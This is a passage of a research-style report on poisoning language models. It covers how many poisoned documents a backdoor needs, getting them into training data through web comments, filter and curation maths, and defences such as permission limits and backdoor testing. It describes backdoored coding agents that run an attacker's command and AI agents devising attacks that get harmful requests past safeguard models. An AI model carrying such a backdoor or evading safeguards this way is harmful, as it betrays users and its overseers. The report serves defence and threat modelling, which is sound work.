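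The 34% and 5% figures don't contradict each other, because the questions were different. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had spread, and two of its three prompts pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. Its figure measures how chatbots perform on a hard test, not how often ordinary users see propaganda. Data voids don't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist could fill them deliberately.

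Neither study examined what the models had trained on. The sites are public, so some of their pages may well be in training sets. A better test would be to switch off web search, ask neutral questions, and compare models trained before and after the network grew. There is strong evidence that the models found the pages through web search, but no one has yet shown that the pages poisoned their training data.

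### The observed cases compared

The table leaves out distillation campaigns, which copy models rather than corrupt them.

| Case | What the attackers reached | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages in 2022 | Live inputs | Strong, because researchers inspected the pages |
| Mass emails aimed at Gmail's filter | Training data | Strong for the attempts, weaker for their effect |
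| Sabotaged labels | Training data | Weak, from one anonymous survey reply |
| Peptide sellers on Reddit | Retrieved documents | Good for the spam, weaker for its effect on answers |
| The hot-dog page | Retrieved documents | Strong, given how quickly it worked |
| The rabies story | Retrieved documents | Strong, because the answer cited its source |
| Poison Fountain | Unknown, though aimed at training data | Strong for the attempt, none for an effect |
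| Pravda network | Retrieved documents, possibly training data | Strong for retrieval, none for training |

### Whether AI agents lower the skill required

Simple attacks may be common partly because sophisticated ones require scarce expertise. AI agents could make that expertise easier to get. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against evasion without human help. One agent broke 75% of the defences that had been simplified into teaching exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger model broke 21% of the original ones.

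Those models are now well over a year old. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code improve on existing methods of attacking language models. Its methods got up to 40% of harmful requests past one safeguard model, while no existing method exceeded 10%. Against a model trained to resist malicious instructions, they succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 56% for the best existing method. The Claude models that planted backdoors by editing parameters directly are a later example.

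AI agents can now do work that until recently required a specialist, which makes forecasts based on how attackers behaved in 2022 less reliable. Attackers generally choose the easiest method that works, and optimisation may become easy once an agent does the programming.

Agents help much less with access. In these experiments, the agents developed their attacks on models whose parameters they could see, but three quarters of the companies that Grosse and colleagues surveyed kept their models closed. An agent can write 250 poisoned documents in minutes, but the documents still have to get into the training set, and a language model's revisions didn't significantly help Graf and colleagues with that. For now, agents are probably most useful to people who attack open-weight models or use them as surrogates.

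### Rare or undetected

The number of confirmed attacks depends on how many take place and how many of those someone discovers. If N attacks happen and the chance of discovering each one is d, the expected number of confirmed attacks is

N × d

Two confirmed cases could mean four attacks if half of all attacks are discovered, or 200 if 1% are. No one has a good estimate of the discovery rate. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how detectable attacks are, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use.

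For backdoors, d is probably low. Standard benchmarks didn't expose the poisoned command-line agents. A developer would have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of millions, or guess the trigger. A successful attacker would also have good reason to keep quiet.

But there are also good reasons to think attackers rarely poison pretraining data. Someone who does may wait many months for a result, can't be sure the documents will pass the filters, and may find that post-training has removed the backdoor, while planting a page for a chatbot to retrieve can work within a day. Carlini and colleagues also found no sign of poisoning through expired domains.

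The attacker's goal affects how strongly the lack of confirmed cases suggests that attacks rarely succeed. Indiscriminate poisoning and commercial promotion have to affect many users' answers to be worth the trouble, so somebody would probably notice a large success. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence that such successes are rare, though not that attempts are. It is much weaker evidence for backdoors with a secret trigger, because a successful attack would look the same as no attack until someone used the trigger.

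AI developers could reduce some of this uncertainty. Poison Fountain and the Pravda network both operate in public, so a developer could search its training data for their material and publish how much its filters missed.

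## Whether larger training sets make poisoning easier, and what threat models should assume

Souly and colleagues conclude that backdoor attacks get easier as models grow. Developers gather more and more text from places where outsiders can write, while the attacker needs about as many poisoned documents as before. The full argument has five premises:

1. The poison count needed stays roughly constant as the training set grows.
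2. A larger training set offers more places to insert poison.
3. The inclusion probability doesn't fall to match.
4. The effect survives post-training.
5. Defenders can't find so few examples.

Even if all five are true, they show only that poisoning gets no harder. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the corpus, and gets 4% of planted ones in, has to plant about 6,300 whether the corpus holds a billion documents or ten billion. The attacker's work shrinks only if the extra places are easier to write to, or if the developer starts collecting a larger share of the web. If the developer went from collecting a tenth of all suitable pages to a fifth, the attacker would need half as many random attempts. If the web doubled in size and the developer still collected a tenth of it, the number of attempts would stay the same.

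### Harder behaviours and larger counts

The 250-document result is for making a model output gibberish, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the high success rates took about 500,000 short documents. Those runs all used 100 billion training tokens, so they can't show whether a larger model would need the same number of documents or the same share of the data.

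The difference is enormous at commercial scale. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 520 billion parameters most efficiently may take 11 trillion tokens.

| If the larger model needs | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of 11 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 500,000 | 100 million | 0.0009% |
| The same share | 55 million | 11 billion | 0.1% |

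A more complex behaviour should take more poisoned documents to teach, but the number needed still shouldn't grow with the size of the training corpus. The best argument for this is that clean documents without the trigger don't counteract the poison, however complex the behaviour. Fine-tuning experiments on secret tool calls fit this prediction, but nobody has tested it properly in pretraining.

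For two other kinds of attack, the premise is probably false. Halder and colleagues found that indiscriminate damage depends on the poison rate, so a fixed amount of poison does less harm in a larger corpus. An attack on a whole category of inputs also needs more poison as the clean data grows. NIST describes attacks of this type in which the number of poisoned examples is proportional to the size of the category. Planting false claims that clean documents contradict probably also takes more poison in a larger corpus.

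### Growth that adds no openings

Training sets can grow without including more of the open web. Licensed books, text from the developer's own models and repeated passes over the same pages all add tokens but give outsiders no new places to plant poisoned text. Repeated passes might still help the attacker, because the model trains on each poisoned document again. Nobody seems to have tested whether training four times on 63 poisoned documents works as well as training once on 250.

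A single source's share of a training corpus shrinks as developers add pages from elsewhere. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would have poisoned about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus. In the later Dolma 3, the whole of Wikipedia is only 0.067% of the documents. The first figure is a share of tokens and the second a share of documents, so they aren't directly comparable. Wikipedia's shrinking share protects the model against attacks that need a certain proportion of the data, but not against an attacker who needs 250 articles.

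The total size of a training set also doesn't show how much text it contains in each language. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in a language that has little text online. For attacks that depend on the share of poisoned text, the easiest target may therefore be a small national-language model rather than the largest commercial one.

### Stricter curation

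The third premise has the least evidence. The estimate that 0.13% of random attempts succeed, or 4% of the comments that were posted, comes from one set of filters and one crawl. No series of measurements shows whether this success rate has risen or fallen as corpora have grown.

Developers with more text than they need can filter it more strictly, which would remove more poisoned pages. But the filters that Graf and colleagues tested score the quality of a whole page and don't detect tampering, so a stricter threshold would remove harmless pages too. A filter for duplicate documents removed none of the planted comments, presumably because the pages around them were all different. Developers who publish their sources and filters also let attackers study them in advance, although nobody has measured how much that would help.

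The number of attempts is n / p, where n is the count needed and p is the inclusion probability. The table shows how this number, starting from 6,300 comments, could change when a corpus grows tenfold.

| Assumption | Documents needed | Inclusion probability | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither number changes | 250 | 4% | 6,300 |
| The count grows as fast as the pretraining results allow | 440 | 4% | 11,000 |
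| Curation halves the inclusion probability | 250 | 2% | 13,000 |
| The count grows in proportion to the corpus | 2,500 | 4% | 63,000 |
| Curation cuts the inclusion probability to a tenth | 250 | 0.4% | 63,000 |

The last two rows give the same result, so curation that improved as fast as the corpus grew would make poisoning harder even if 250 documents were always enough. Still, 63,000 comments is not many for an attacker with automated tools.

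### Documents needed in the finished model

In the formula, n should be the number of documents needed to affect the model that people actually use. Evidence is lacking that a few hundred would be enough. Souly and colleagues leave open whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In one training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the finished command-line agent wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of prompts.

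Backdoors have survived post-training when the amount of poisoned data was larger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the agents' backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. An earlier gibberish backdoor survived with a million poisoned tokens, about as much text as 600 of the documents Souly and colleagues used. An attacker may therefore need hundreds of poisoned documents for a gibberish backdoor and far more for one that produces commands.

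Many developers also add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training, where they give high-quality data more weight. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists midtraining's effect on poison as unknown. If midtraining and post-training together remove whatever a few hundred documents can plant, web poisoning on that scale would mainly threaten people who use models straight from pretraining. An attacker targeting a finished chatbot would have to plant far more text or gain access to the post-training data.

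### Filtering out all but 250 documents

Suppose 10,000 poisoned documents reach a developer's last filter and 250 are enough for the attack. The filter can let through at most 249, so it has to remove at least 9,751 of them, which is more than 97.5%. In general, if A documents arrive and n are enough, the filter must remove a share greater than

1 − n / A

| Poisoned documents arriving | The filter must remove more than |
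|---|---|
| 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% |

A careful developer would aim higher, because the true threshold could be anywhere above 100 documents. Getting 10,000 down to 100 means removing 99%.

A filter for poisoned documents can be useful even if it wrongly flags many harmless ones, because the developer can discard everything it flags without checking. In a corpus of a billion documents, a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag a million of them along with the 9,751 poisoned ones. Fewer than one flagged document in 100 would be poisoned, and nobody could check them all by hand, but discarding them all would remove only about 0.1% of the data.

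*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning that they must catch almost every poisoned document. This is hard when a filter's designers have never seen the poison. The paper's most effective poison was ordinary prose, with no chat formatting to search for. Poisoned documents that share a style or a source are also likely to be caught or missed together, so a filter with high average recall may still miss every document from a particular attacker.

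Souly and colleagues see one advantage for the defender. The attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model, using methods that may not have existed when the attacker wrote the documents. The advantage is smaller if the developer finds the poison only after training. Graf and colleagues note that repairing a model may then mean retraining it from scratch.

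Each of the five premises is too uncertain to support the conclusion that poisoning gets easier as training sets grow. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that adding clean data does little by itself to protect a model from simple backdoors.

### What to write down in a threat model

A threat model should give the poison count, the poison rate and the number of tokens together, because the count means little without the length of the documents and the rate means little without the size of the corpus. It should also state the attacker's knowledge, the entry route and the stage of training. The table gives these details for three pretraining attacks, and its last row assumes that 4% of planted comments get into the training data.

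| | Gibberish | Agent running a command | Brand preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Souly and colleagues | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Graf and colleagues |
| Model size | 13 billion parameters | 4 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Poison count | 250 documents | About 500,000 documents | About 10,400 exchanges |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 100 million | 520,000 |
| Poison rate | 0.00016% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
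| Attacker's knowledge | Not specified | Nothing about the model or its training | Public filtering tools |
| Entry route tested | None | None | Web comments, in a separate experiment |
| Stage when measured | Before post-training | After all post-training | After fine-tuning |
| Result | Gibberish after the trigger | 50.9% of single attempts, with the ordinary trigger | Brand favoured 2.3 points more often |
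| Comments to post | 6,300 | 13 million | 260,000 |

The last row is suspect because Graf and colleagues measured the 4% for short, fluent comments, not for gibberish or technical documents. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against combining results this way. He links experiments into possible attack paths "without assuming that success probabilities transfer across experiments". By his standard, a chain of laboratory results remains hypothetical until somebody observes the whole chain. No published experiment has followed poison from a live website through a developer's filters and into a finished commercial model.

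The inclusion probability can also mislead because it is ambiguous. A figure of 4% might mean that each comment has a one-in-25 chance of reaching any given developer's corpus, in which case the attacker can make up for the low probability by posting more. It might also mean that one developer in 25 keeps every comment and the others keep none, in which case no number of comments will reach the other 24. A threat model should therefore give the probability for a particular developer's data pipeline, or at least a range.

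Even if the chances are independent, 6,300 comments would yield 250 only on average, so the attacker would fall short about half the time. About 7,000 comments would give the attacker a 95% chance of reaching 250.

To turn attempts into money, let c be the cost of one attempt, s the chance that the planted behaviour reaches users and works, and V what that would be worth to the attacker. The attack pays if

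s × V > c × n / p

If each comment cost one cent, 6,300 comments would cost $63 and 13 million would cost $130,000. Neither sum would stop a government or a large criminal group, which would probably care more about the chance of success than the price.

### What official guidance assumes

NIST's taxonomy describes attackers by what they can control. For generative AI, it lists four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, the ability to submit queries, and control of resources such as web pages that the model reads while in use. This list separates poisoning a training set from poisoning a search result, two attacks that news reports often confuse.

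The taxonomy is vaguer about amounts. In it, NIST says that poisoning may be practical because it requires "a relatively small portion of the total dataset", but later experiments called into question whether poisoned data should be measured as a share of the dataset. NIST published this edition in March 2025, seven months before Souly and colleagues' paper. It has promised revisions as attacks develop, but the changes listed on its web page so far are corrections. The taxonomy's definition of training-data control also assumes that the attacker has already inserted or altered examples, so it leaves out the probability that those examples will be included in the training set.

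The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews the evidence for policymakers. It finds that filtering training data can prevent some unwanted capabilities, but that filtering at scale is expensive, makes mistakes and can lower the quality of the data. Filtering also seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, which suggests that it may work less well against backdoors, since these are very narrow behaviours. The comparison is loose, though, because much of this research concerns openly dangerous subjects, such as virology, rather than text that an attacker has disguised.

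Some summaries for policymakers now quote the figure of 250 documents and add that such attacks need few resources regardless of model size. The figure is accurate for the gibberish backdoor, but the claim about resources leaves out the effort of getting documents past the filters and the lack of evidence that so few would affect a finished model. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a news article on the international report, notes that security leaders have to judge their exposure without reliable benchmarks.

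The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* collects attacks from academic papers and other sources, and assumes that organisations also need conventional security. Such security may matter more for poisoning than the catalogue suggests. An employee can sabotage labels without controlling web pages or relying on a crawler to collect them, and in the practitioner surveys outsiders usually had no access to training data.

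The right assumptions therefore depend on who is writing the threat model. A developer that pretrains on the web should assume that strangers with no knowledge of the model can get several hundred documents into the corpus, and should test whether that many could change the finished product. A company that trains a classifier on its own records should worry first about insiders and any data customers can submit. A business that downloads someone else's model should assume that whoever uploaded it may have controlled all the fine-tuning data, which makes the number of poisoned documents irrelevant. NIST suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing the surrounding software accordingly.

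### Which defences raise the attacker's cost

Filters and other curation lower p. The table shows how many comments an attacker would have to post to get 250 into the corpus under different defences, again starting from 6,300. The figures for rewriting use the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured.

| Defence | Comments to post |
|---|---|
| None beyond the usual filters | 6,300 |
| Rewriting pages, if the poison is a claim about a brand | 9,700 |
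| A filter that catches 97.5% of the poison | 250,000 |
| Rewriting pages, if the poison is gibberish after a trigger | 530,000 |
| Removing all comments before training | No number is enough |

Removing comments completely prevents poisoning through comments, but doesn't prevent it by other routes. Hashes are similarly limited. They stop an attacker from swapping the file at an old address, but a hash recorded after the attacker posts a page will match the poisoned version. Someone also has to publish the hashes, and every developer has to check them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* argues more broadly that several provenance defences assume institutional coordination that doesn't yet exist.

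Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating new comments as riskier. This would work best against a sudden campaign. An attacker who posted slowly over several years would look more like an ordinary user, but would have to wait longer for a result.

Website owners can raise c, the cost of an attempt, by requiring an account, limiting how fast people can post and removing repetitive comments. Of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, 85.2% run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could affect much of the web at once. Website owners would bear the burden of protecting AI companies, though many already want less spam.

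Testing the finished model for backdoors lowers s, the chance that the backdoor reaches users, without changing the count needed or the inclusion probability. If a test catches half of all backdoors before release, the attacker's expected gain falls by half, just as if the attack had become twice as expensive. Nobody can yet reliably estimate what share of backdoors testing catches. Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger, but NIST notes that they assume it sits in a fixed place in the poisoned examples. Methods that look for unusual training examples work better when the attacker controls a large fraction of the data, but developers of large models worry about attackers who control a small fraction.

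Limits on what a deployed model may do reduce V, the value of a successful attack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* considers this more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because the agent eventually has to run a command, whatever the trigger. The developer can confine the agent to an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. Matsuoka adds that an agent without permission to change protected files can't delete them by itself, and that backups need separate protection so that a compromised agent can't destroy those too.

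These limits work even if the developer never discovers the backdoor, but they make the agent less useful. Bengio and colleagues note that isolation prevents some tasks, and that people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much. The experiments tested only a fixed command. A backdoor that added a subtle flaw to each program the agent wrote would be much harder to block, because the agent is supposed to write programs.

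Limiting the actions a model can take doesn't protect against a planted brand preference or a false medical claim, because the answer itself does the harm. The developer has to vet the training data and check the model's answers on subjects that someone has a reason to distort. A developer with a small security budget might therefore spend it on restricting permissions if it sells a coding agent, and on vetting data sources if it sells a medical chatbot.
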